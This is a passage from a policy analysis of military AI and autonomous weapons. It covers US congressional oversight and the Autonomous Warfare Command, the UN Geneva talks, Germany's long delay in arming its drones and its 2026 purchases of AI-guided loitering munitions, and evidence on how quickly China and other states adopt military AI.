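| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver of the directive, with the reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

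The fiscal 2026 act also requires the annual report to cover legal reviews of the weapons. Its rule on waivers partly answers a complaint in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. After the 2023 revision, the clinic objected that high-level officials could waive the review and that there was "little transparency". The Pentagon must now tell a few lawmakers about each waiver, but it can wait up to a month after issuing one, and the secretary may put details in a classified annex. The law does not require the Pentagon to tell the public.

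The reporting laws are more useful than they look because lawmakers can respond to a report by refusing to fund the weapon. But this works only if a committee wants to stop it. The laws do not limit what the Pentagon may build, and a waiver takes effect even if Congress objects.

The same act contains several provisions on how the Pentagon governs AI. Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and the Institute for Law & AI lists others on assessing AI models, testing them in "digital sandboxes" and securing the systems the department buys. Congress was readier to restrict where military AI comes from than what it may do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 forbids the Pentagon to buy or use AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek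 and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The secretary can grant exceptions case by case.

### The bills that followed the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 moved Congress closer to regulating autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes at least five bills, mostly from Democrats, and attributes them to growing unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, including Hegseth's "any lawful use" order. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements. It went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June.

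The committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act two days later. It largely adopted a different bill, which Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced with Chris Coons, and it included substantial parts of another by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted this text. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own authority. It would also require autonomous weapons to:

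- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets.

The draft would require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses. Its only absolute prohibition is on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

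The draft would be the strictest American law on the subject if it passed, but it would not satisfy the majority in the polls, because an operator who watches a weapon and can stop it has not approved the attack. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. Republicans could support the draft because it put conditions on a policy they favoured.

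The House Armed Services Committee approved a much thinner version on 5 June. It requires the Pentagon to update its directive considering many of the same issues, but leaves most of the detail to the department. Both chambers have to agree on one text, and in the summer Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. If Congress passed them, they would go to a president who had just ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

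Voters put little pressure on either chamber because military AI was not a prominent issue in the November 2026 elections. Democrats did well and may reintroduce the bills in the new Congress, since they wrote most of them. Their gains would matter less for the Reed and Coons text, which Republican senators had already accepted in committee. The dispute with Anthropic got lawmakers to act faster than thirteen years of campaigning had, perhaps because it made them notice that the Pentagon had set the rules itself.

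### Money and a new command

The Pentagon went ahead with its plans for autonomous weapons without waiting for these drafts. The Senate committee wanted the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, to make sure that autonomous systems behave as expected. In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A testing requirement may do little if the office has too few testers. The cut is only a proposal, but it is evidence that the department would give up checks before speed if it had to choose.

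On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots throughout the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run American operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A project team must gather scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November in which the team's leaders set deadlines for the Pentagon to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

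Congress must authorise a new combatant command, so lawmakers can block this one. Under the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which would let much of the work begin under existing powers. Congress also looks unlikely to refuse on principle, because the Senate committee's draft called for a robotics and autonomous systems command before Hegseth announced his.

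The command's approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" quickly and in quantity. This does not prove that the Pentagon is about to field large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets, since people steer many unmanned machines remotely. But drones become harder to steer when an enemy jams their radio links, and the Congressional Research Service gives this situation as the reason armed forces might want lethal autonomous weapons. A force with many more drones will therefore have more reason to let some of them attack autonomously, and the directive already allows it to ask for permission.

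### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups now called Stop Killer Robots, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Talks began there in 2014, and any of the 128 member states can block a text by objecting.

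For almost a decade the Geneva talks had no instruction to produce rules. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft after each session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view. The experts then reached consensus on the elements, according to a United Nations transcript.

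Even the sceptical governments had accepted a common description of the subject, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations at the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they wanted a binding protocol, an addition to the convention that each state could join.

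The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a weaker agreement. The experts have a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is over. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, describes hours of argument that night over a handful of words. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

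### What each side wants

The United States favours voluntary norms. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes US and Russian resistance to both countries' wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. American officials already impose reviews and tests on themselves through the directive, so they seem to object less to the content of rules than to making them binding, since a treaty would be harder to waive or rewrite than an internal order.

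Russia contends that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that any new text must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The first claim has some force, since an army must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon it uses. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote those laws for human decisions, and that the laws do not settle how much control a person must keep or who is responsible when software picks the wrong target. Israel also opposed binding rules.

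China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. It has since limited the weapons it considers unacceptable to those that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and kill indiscriminately. Armies would have little use for such weapons, so China can support a ban on them without giving up much. Neither Reuters nor Jurist named China among the governments that held out in November.

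Reuters counted about 100 states that backed binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots gives the figure as 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a lower bar. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and regretted in ICRC (2026) that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate them. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

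People on the same side disagreed about what the conference had achieved. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired it, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result significant. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. The more favourable view is reasonable on procedure, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements. But on current plans, the Pentagon's new command will have been running for more than a year before the text is due.

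### What the campaign has changed

No government is known to have cancelled or postponed a weapon because of the campaign. This is only weak evidence that the campaign has had no effect, since a ministry could drop a weapon quietly and leave no public record. But the governments that build the most advanced weapons publicly opposed binding rules, which suggests that campaigners' criticism does not worry them much.

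Autonomous weapons have spread more slowly than campaigners feared in 2013. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely used. The campaign probably deserves little credit for this, because software that recognises targets reliably was hard to build, as Project Maven's early years showed, and remotely piloted drones were good enough for most purposes while their radio links held. The war in Ukraine has since given several armies a strong reason to automate.

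The campaign's strongest claim is that it has influenced what governments say and how they check themselves. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes Liang's reporting, says the directive's phrase about human judgement has allowed senior officials to insist over the years that the United States is not building "killer robots". The campaign helped make that label one officials wanted to avoid, though it did not write the phrase about human judgement. The Pentagon was still giving such assurances during its dispute with Anthropic.

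Officials give up little by making such denials, because the directive never forbade the weapons. Opponents can still use them, since lawmakers can write an official's promise of human involvement into a bill. The Senate draft tries to turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into specific duties. Such promises may also matter less now. In 2026 the Pentagon punished a company for putting a similar limit in its contract, and then put the words "autonomous warfare" in the name of a command. These decisions suggest it does not fear being associated with autonomous warfare.

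The Pentagon adopted its senior approval reviews before the campaign existed, and lawmakers added the reporting requirements later. The waiver rule in the fiscal 2026 act matches a complaint critics had made for years, so their arguments may well have contributed to it. Even so, the rule changes only the terms on which the Pentagon builds these weapons. The two reviews must take some time, but the Pentagon would test and legally review a new weapon anyway, and it can waive the approvals in urgent cases. Public opposition therefore probably causes little delay.

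Campaigners look to the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a model. Talks under the same Geneva convention failed to produce a ban in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and more than 120 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the United States hardly used such mines in the two decades that followed. After the conference in November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for supporters to take the issue elsewhere, and some former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention.

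Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, and 98 supporters would be enough to start one, but it would be harder to make effective than the landmine ban. Mines had killed and maimed many civilians, and campaigners could photograph the victims. Many officers thought mines dispensable, and an inspector could recognise one. An autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely piloted one, and a software update could turn one into the other. Armed forces also expect autonomy to become more useful, whereas mines were an old weapon. Even the landmine treaty has weakened under threat, as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided in 2025 to leave it.

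## Germany's delay in arming its drones

Unlike Congress or the Geneva talks, the German parliament delayed a weapon. The defence ministry had wanted armed drones since about 2012, but lawmakers did not approve missiles for them until April 2022. Opposition within one governing party probably caused between 16 months and three years of the delay.

These drones are not AI weapons, because a pilot flies them by remote control and people decide whether to fire each missile and can abort it in flight. The case is still relevant to military AI, partly because many German opponents saw armed drones as a step towards weapons that choose their own targets, and partly because AI weapons have to get through the same parliamentary committee. In 2026 that committee voted on drones that do carry AI, which tests whether the earlier restraint lasted.

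### A junior partner's veto

The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, must approve every military purchase worth more than €25 million, so lawmakers can block a weapon by rejecting a single request. Coalitions usually govern Germany, and the parties in them do not normally outvote each other, which gives even a small governing party a veto.

From 2013 to 2021 the Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, governed with the Social Democrats (SPD). After the 2017 election, the parties that favoured armed drones had a majority without the SPD, with 420 of the 709 seats. But 94 of those seats belonged to the far-right Alternative for Germany, and the CDU was not going to bring down its own government by relying on far-right votes to buy the drones. Opponents therefore only had to win over the leaders of the SPD, which held 153 seats.

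### Postponed from one coalition to the next

Thomas de Maizière, then defence minister, began arguing publicly for armed drones in 2012. In 2013, 128 civic groups signed an appeal headed "No Combat Drones!", according to *Breath-Taking Progress*, an article on a German site critical of the country's foreign policy. The SPD's executive also declared its opposition to armed drones that year. When the SPD and the CDU/CSU formed a government that autumn, their coalition agreement called for a thorough debate before any decision.

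In 2016 the ministry chose to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry missiles. Army Recognition's *Germany to invest EUR 152 mn to arm its MALE Heron TP* reports that the American maker of the rival Reaper drone challenged the choice in court and lost. Fortune (2017) reported that by June 2017 some SPD lawmakers had reservations about leasing an aircraft that could be armed. The lease was delayed until after that September's election.

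In June 2018 the Bundestag finally approved a nine-year, €717 million deal for five drones, to be used only for unarmed reconnaissance. A new coalition agreement had again postponed the decision on arming them with missiles. Parliament would decide only after a detailed assessment of the questions this raised in international law, constitutional law and ethics.

That assessment took two years to start. SPD (2021), the final report of an SPD working group, blames a "years-long blockade" in the defence ministry, which held its first discussion in May 2020 and declared the debate over on 3 July. The CDU-led ministry wanted the missiles, so it had no motive to block the assessment. It may have seen no hurry while the aircraft were still on order.

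The defence ministry's best example for arming drones in *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020) came from Kunduz in Afghanistan. On 31 August 2019, the crew of an unarmed German drone watched Taliban fighters set up a rocket launcher near the German camp. The fighters fired eight rockets, and four landed inside the camp. Nobody was hurt, because the crew had warned the camp, but an armed drone could have destroyed the launcher. Critics replied that the armed forces did not need armed drones because no German soldier had been killed by enemy action since 2014, as *Heron TP in Israel* (2022) notes.

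### The refusal of December 2020

In autumn 2020 Germany looked certain to arm its drones. The SPD had forced a public hearing on 5 October, after which its members on the defence committee came out in favour of arming them, against the executive's 2013 decision, according to Forum DL21 (2020), a left-wing group within the party. The ministry had prepared the purchase contract and expected approval before Christmas, but the SPD then refused to approve it.

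Norbert Walter-Borjans, the SPD's co-leader, said that only a very thin line separated defending soldiers' lives from "killing with a joystick", the broadcaster DW reported. Rolf Mützenich, who led the party's lawmakers, said that the debate the coalition had promised had not taken place. Fritz Felgentreu, the party's defence spokesman, resigned over the decision (World BEYOND War's *German Government Coalition In Turmoil* (2020)). The finance ministry, under the SPD's Olaf Scholz, did not pass the request on to the committees, which never voted.

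Mützenich had a point about the ministry's debate, which lasted two months and had no audience because of the pandemic. But Germans had been arguing about armed drones for seven years, and the SPD had held its own hearing in October. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Berlin Cable* interpreted the SPD's refusal as preparation for opposition ahead of the 2021 election. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, saw security policy as a way for the party to rebuild its identity.

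Some in the SPD also opposed armed drones out of conviction. The Berlin SPD had resolved on 31 October to reject them on principle, adopting Zimmermann and Budweg's motion *Militärische Drohnen einschränken* (2020). In the days before the refusal, campaigners arranged for SPD lawmakers to talk to American veterans of the US drone programme, who warned them not to repeat its mistakes, according to Attac's *Drohnen-Debatte* (2020). Walter-Borjans and Mützenich both came from the party's left, so they probably already agreed with the veterans.

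### What voters wanted

The SPD's refusal did not follow public opinion. Masuhr and Schaal (2026) report in *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, a study from a Bundeswehr think tank in Hamburg, that a relative majority of Germans supported arming drones even before 2022. Supporters were the largest group, but not necessarily more than half. People who thought well of the armed forces were the most likely to support arming drones.

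Public opinion may have been less favourable at first. According to a German headline from April 2013, a majority found combat drones suspect, though pollsters may have worded the question differently then. In BMVg's *Trendradar 2021* (2021), a collection of official survey data, 58 per cent of respondents in 2020 wanted Germany to help deal with international crises and 36 per cent wanted it to keep out. Most accepted training and stabilisation missions but were sceptical of combat. The ministry presented the armed drone as protection for soldiers, while opponents presented it as a tool for killing people from a distance, and both descriptions matched something the public believed.

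Few Germans seem to have based their vote on whether to arm the drones. The SPD blocked missiles for the drones in December 2020, won the election in September 2021 and agreed to the missiles two months later. Nobody has shown that either decision lost the party support.

### A change of mind before the invasion

The SPD began to reverse itself almost a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March 2021 its executive set up the working group under the former justice minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin. Its 13 members included lawmakers, a peace researcher and an officer from the soldiers' association. On 12 October the group advised that the party could consider arming drones to protect soldiers on missions abroad, with two members dissenting.

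All 13 agreed on the conditions. The government would have to ban extrajudicial killings, publish binding rules for using the drones and reject fully automated ones. Parliament would have to explicitly allow armed drones in each mission's mandate. Whoever decided to fire would have to be in the area of operations, on the theory that a person who shares the danger judges it better.

The coalition agreement that the SPD reached with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats in late 2021 included the arming of drones, according to Overt Defense (2022). The Greens had moved even further than the SPD, as their leaders in parliament had called on the government a year earlier neither to buy nor to use armed drones (Göring-Eckardt and Hofreiter (2020), in *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen*). The SPD's youth wing attacked the agreement at the party's congress on 11 December and got the executive to reopen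 the question, according to press reports collected by Rassbach in *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen*.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the argument over arming the drones. On 6 April 2022, six weeks into the war, the budget committee approved 140 missiles for about €152 million, 80 for possible combat and 60 for training. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) linked the vote to the shock of the war. But the governing parties had already committed to arming the drones, so they would probably have approved the missiles even without the war, though the SPD's youth wing might have delayed the vote by some months or won tighter conditions.

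Thorsten Frei, a senior CDU lawmaker, welcomed the vote but did not believe the SPD had really changed its position (Frei (2022), in *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*). He called the conditions attached to it a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces. The main conditions required parliament to explicitly approve any combat use, crews to work from the area of operations, and two parliamentary committees to approve binding rules for the drones.

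The ministry's report of July 2020 already contained much of this. It stated that German crews work in the area of operations as a matter of principle and that parliament must approve any armed deployment abroad, and it ruled out extrajudicial killing. After another 21 months of argument, the opponents had gained a mention of drones in each mandate and a say over the rules. Their opposition mainly delayed the arming of the drones, and changed the terms a little.

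### How many years opposition cost

The table sorts the wait by cause.

| Period | What held up armed drones | Effect of political opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | The coalition wanted a debate first, and the ministry had not chosen an aircraft | Unclear |
| 2016 to mid-2017 | A competitor's court case | None |
| Mid-2017 to June 2018 | SPD reservations, an election and slow coalition talks | Part of about a year |
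| June 2018 to December 2020 | Parliament put off the missiles, the ministry was slow to start the debate, and the aircraft had not arrived | Perhaps a year or more |
| December 2020 to April 2022 | The SPD's refusal | Nearly all of 16 months |
| From April 2022 | Work on the missiles, then war in Israel | None directly |

The 16 months are the firmest figure, because the contract was ready and only the SPD stood in the way. The estimate of three years depends on when Germany would have had armed drones if parliament had bought the missiles together with the lease in June 2018. After the vote of April 2022, the government expected the first armed drones in mid-2024, about 27 months later, according to Bundesregierung's *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, an answer to a parliamentary question. Counting 27 months from June 2018 gives September 2020, but the aircraft were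 not due until 2021, so the missiles would have waited for them. Germany would then have had armed drones in 2021, roughly three years before mid-2024.

France provides a check on the 27 months. Its defence minister, Florence Parly, announced in September 2017 that France would arm its Reaper drones, and a French Reaper made its first strike in Mali in December 2019, also 27 months later. Germany's delay is longer when the two decisions are compared directly, since Germany's came in April 2022, 55 months after France's.

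That figure is too high to attribute to opinion. France had been flying Reapers over the Sahel since 2014 and was fighting a war there, while Germany was mostly training soldiers and carrying out surveillance. A French president can send forces into action without asking parliament first. The Reaper came with American missiles that other air forces already used, whereas Germany was buying a special missile for a drone it did not yet have.

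Britain began firing missiles from its own Reapers in Afghanistan in 2008, 16 years before Germany planned to arm its drones. France was 11 years behind Britain, although no French party had used a veto like the SPD's. Most of the gap between any two of these countries must come from the wars they were fighting and the aircraft they had bought.

The plan for 2024 also failed. The German air force said that the military situation in Israel had delayed its armed drones (Wall, in *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP*). Germany kept its aircraft there, and Shephard Media's *Germany green-lights Israel’s use of Heron TP combat UAV on Hamas* reported that it let Israel use two of them against Hamas in October 2023. In June 2026, Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*, still described the German Heron TP as a reconnaissance aircraft. On 4 November the budget committee approved a further purchase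 of weapons for it, and CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026) described its armed use as still to come.

The refusal of 2020 may have left the programme exposed to the war in Israel. Had parliament bought the missiles that December, the planned 27 months of work would have ended in March 2023, seven months before the Hamas attack. On that reckoning, a political delay of 16 months grew into one of more than three and a half years. This assumes that the work would have gone to plan, which military projects seldom do. It is quite possible that the drones would have been late anyway and that the war would still have delayed them further.

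Germany wanted the drones for its missions in Afghanistan and Mali, but its troops left Afghanistan in 2021 and Mali in 2023. The soldiers in Kunduz never received the missiles. Even without the refusal of December 2020, the missiles would have arrived too late for Afghanistan and reached Mali only for the last few months. Christine Lambrecht, who as an SPD lawmaker had clashed with the CDU in 2017 over postponing defence purchases, was defence minister by June 2022. In a speech published by Bundesregierung (2022), she complained that important decisions had dragged on far too long and gave the arming of drones as an example.

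### AI-guided drones in 2026

A loitering munition, which journalists often call a kamikaze drone, circles over an area and destroys its target by crashing into it. After small trial orders in 2025, the ministry asked parliament in early 2026 for far larger contracts. These weapons use AI. Helsing, a German company founded to build military AI, says that its HX-2 can find and attack a target even after losing its radio link, and that a human operator remains responsible for critical decisions.

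| Maker | Drone | First order | Most the contract could reach | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | HX-2 | about €268 million | €1.46 billion | 25 February 2026 |
| Stark Defence | Virtus | about €268 million | €2.86 billion | 25 February 2026 |
| Rheinmetall | FV-014 | almost €300 million | almost €2.4 billion | 15 April 2026 |

C4ISRNET's *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) reports the first orders for Helsing and Stark. The ceilings come from procurement papers that the *Financial Times* obtained and DroneXL (2026) summarised, and the Rheinmetall figures are from *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026). In total, the ministry asked for authority to spend about €6.7 billion. The news agency dpa reported plans for tens of thousands of the drones (*Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026)),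 and the first will go to the German brigade in Lithuania.

Parliament capped the Helsing and Stark contracts at €1 billion each and required a new vote for anything above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The ministry must also report on its spending. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt expected the same limits for Rheinmetall. If it was right, lawmakers released at most €3 billion, less than half of the total.

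The reasons were practical. Drone technology changes so fast that a model can be obsolete within months, and the committee wanted to be able to change its mind. Lawmakers also had reason to doubt the drones were ready. In January, DroneXL (2026) had mentioned that the HX-2 suffered setbacks under electronic jamming and that Rheinmetall had failed to produce a working demonstrator. The Greens' publicly reported objection was to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark (Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*). Nobody demanded two more years of ethical debate, although these drones are much closer to choosing their own targets than the Heron TP.

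The SPD was again the junior partner in a government led by the CDU/CSU, and it could have vetoed the drones as it did in 2020. This time the defence minister asking for them, Boris Pistorius, was a member of the SPD. The party has not openly abandoned its principles of 2021. The drones' operators will be with the brigade, near the fighting, and the ministry can say that people decide on every attack.

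The government's definitions also make the principle easy to keep. In its answer of December 2022 it rejected fully autonomous weapons, but defined them as weapons entirely beyond human control. In the same answer it said the armed forces should have weapons with autonomous functions, which can do some things without a person but stay within a framework of human control. A drone that an operator launches, and that finishes its attack alone after the enemy jams the link, probably belongs in the permitted group. Hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy belongs in the rejected group, and some of the bans that governments have offered to accept in Geneva have the same problem.

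Public support does not explain the quick approval of loitering munitions. Masuhr and Schaal report a survey of 2,500 Germans in late 2025 in which 41 per cent rejected the use of AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and 27 per cent favoured it. When the question said that the weapon would itself decide to kill, opposition rose and support fell by about ten points each. In the nine-country survey, Germans had rated a fully autonomous defence system only just above neutral. Remotely piloted drones had more public support but waited years for parliament's approval, while loitering munitions, which are related to the autonomous weapons that more Germans oppose than support, were approved in weeks. The comparison is not exact, because the ministry promises that people will control the loitering munitions, and 87 per cent of the sample wanted human control over military AI.

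The same survey suggests why opponents had less public support to draw on. Seventy-six per cent of respondents agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should come before concerns about autonomous systems, and 4 per cent disagreed. Sixty per cent saw Russia's foreign policy as a threat. The soldiers whom armed drones would have protected in 2020 were on distant missions that many voters doubted, whereas those in Lithuania are there to deter Russia.

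The committee still uses its veto, mostly over cost and quality. In April 2026 it held up a €263 million order for tank containers after the price of each had more than doubled, according to Grosswald's *Germany's Defence Procurement*. The main question about the loitering munitions is now whether they work. The armed forces appear to have finished a first round of live strikes by early September, and expect at least a quarter of the drones to hit their targets in combat (hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026)). Deliveries were due to begin soon afterwards, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) reported. The committee approved the extra weapons for the Heron TP that November. The purchase had once split a coalition, but this time it did not become public at first.

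## Adoption timelines in democracies and autocracies

Autocracies may not adopt military AI faster than democracies, and if they do, the reason may be a war, a larger budget or a stronger industry. Many people conclude that autocracies are faster because nobody there can object. They base this on cases like Germany's, where lawmakers kept missiles off the country's drones for years, which no parliament in Beijing or Moscow could have done.

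The public record gives little support to the claim that autocracies adopt military AI faster than democracies. American troops had target-finding AI by the end of 2017, and two other democracies, Israel and Ukraine, have since used such software in war. China's military seeks a lot of AI from companies, but outsiders can't tell how much of it the military uses. Russian officials admit that their country trails Ukraine. Autocracies did overtake democracies in acquiring armed drones after 2010, but the research that found this attributes it to Chinese exports.

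### Four milestones in six countries

Governments, journalists and researchers have dated four steps towards military AI, though not for every country:

- a national military AI policy, meaning the first official document that commits the country to AI for defence;
- the arrival among troops of AI that finds targets;
- the first fighting in which such software reportedly helped to choose what to strike;
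- generative AI, such as chatbots that write text and code, for everyone in the armed forces.

In the table, "official" means that a government gave the date, and "reported" means that journalists or researchers did. "By" marks the latest possible date for a system that was already in use when somebody described it. "Unknown" means that researchers have looked and cannot tell. A dash means that none of the works cited below gives a date for the step, though the country may well have taken it.

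| Country | Military AI policy | AI for finding targets | Combat use | Generative AI for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April 2017 (official) | End of 2017 (reported) | February 2024 (reported) | December 2025 (official) |
| China | July 2017 (official) | Unknown | None reported by April 2026 | Unknown |
| Russia | – | By April 2026 (reported) | By April 2026 (reported) | – |
| Israel | – | By late 2023 (reported) | By late 2023 (reported) | – |
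| Ukraine | – | By November 2022 (reported) | By November 2022 (reported) | – |
| United Kingdom | 2022 (official) | – | – | – |

*Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recounts that the United States began Project Maven in April 2017 and China published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan that July. Britain's defence AI strategy came out five years later, so the two democracies, Britain and the United States, were much further apart in timing than the United States and China. The documents differ in scope, since the Maven memo set up one team while the Chinese plan covered the economy and society as well as national security. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but that remark did not set out a policy.

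The date given for American combat use, based on Central Command's strikes in Iraq and Syria, depends on what counts as combat use. It would be several years earlier if it included the raid in which an algorithm spotted a hidden man. Ukraine's date has a similar weakness because American officers were already using Maven to send Ukraine the positions of Russian forces by May 2022.

When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. Claude was not added because of the dispute with Anthropic. The other two went live on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon took nearly nine months to add two products whose makers wanted to supply them, and only for unclassified work. A delay of some months after a supplier refuses is therefore weak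 evidence that the refusal caused the delay.

### What China's army asks for

The best evidence on China comes from documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes to attract bidders. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to track American ships and submarines, combine intelligence about a target from several sources, generate deepfakes and recognise people by their walk. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

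Many of the PLA's requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues think this suggests experiments and prototypes, and found no major weapons among the requests. Project Maven moved just as fast at first but still took more than six years to get its own budget line. Short deadlines for prototypes therefore do not show that the PLA will put them into routine use any sooner.

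*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins China's AI-related defence contracts. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence. The study collected 2,857 contract notices from the same two years and focused on the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies had started after 2010. State-owned arms makers and research institutes with old ties to the army still held 11 of the top 15 places.

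The 2,090 Chinese notices that give a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System alone may reach $1.275 billion. The Chinese notices leave out classified purchases, so the comparison understates China's spending relative to America's. Still, it suggests that China's public tenders are mostly trials. Purchases are rising, from 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues report this as a 16 per cent increase, but their figures give 20 per cent.

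PLA units have also been buying generative AI. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted DeepSeek built into a training ground for cyber attacks. That August another wanted it for translation, writing documents and analyzing flight paths, and a further request was to use it to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Each unit was buying for itself, and none of these examples resembles a single service for the whole force like GenAI.mil.

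Some powerful Chinese institutions back the army's use of DeepSeek while others remain sceptical that it is useful, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The US has had a similar dispute, with Pentagon users complaining about GenAI.mil.

None of these documents shows what happened after delivery. Probasco and colleagues note that the requests do not show whether a proposal produced anything the army adopted. Comparing the 9,000 requests with the 2,857 awards would not show how many projects were dropped, because the researchers compiled the two collections separately and the army may not publish every award. American experience shows how large the gap between purchase and use can be. Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected Maven's first algorithms, and the US Army ordered headsets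 that made soldiers ill. The public learned of both from journalists, auditors and testers, but the Chinese army could have similar failures without outsiders hearing of them.

### The obstacles Chinese writers name

Chinese specialists sound cautious about military AI when writing for each other. Many Americans, however, expect China to cut corners on testing to catch up, Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, told Lawfare. His study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it. Army officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry engineers or researchers wrote 16.

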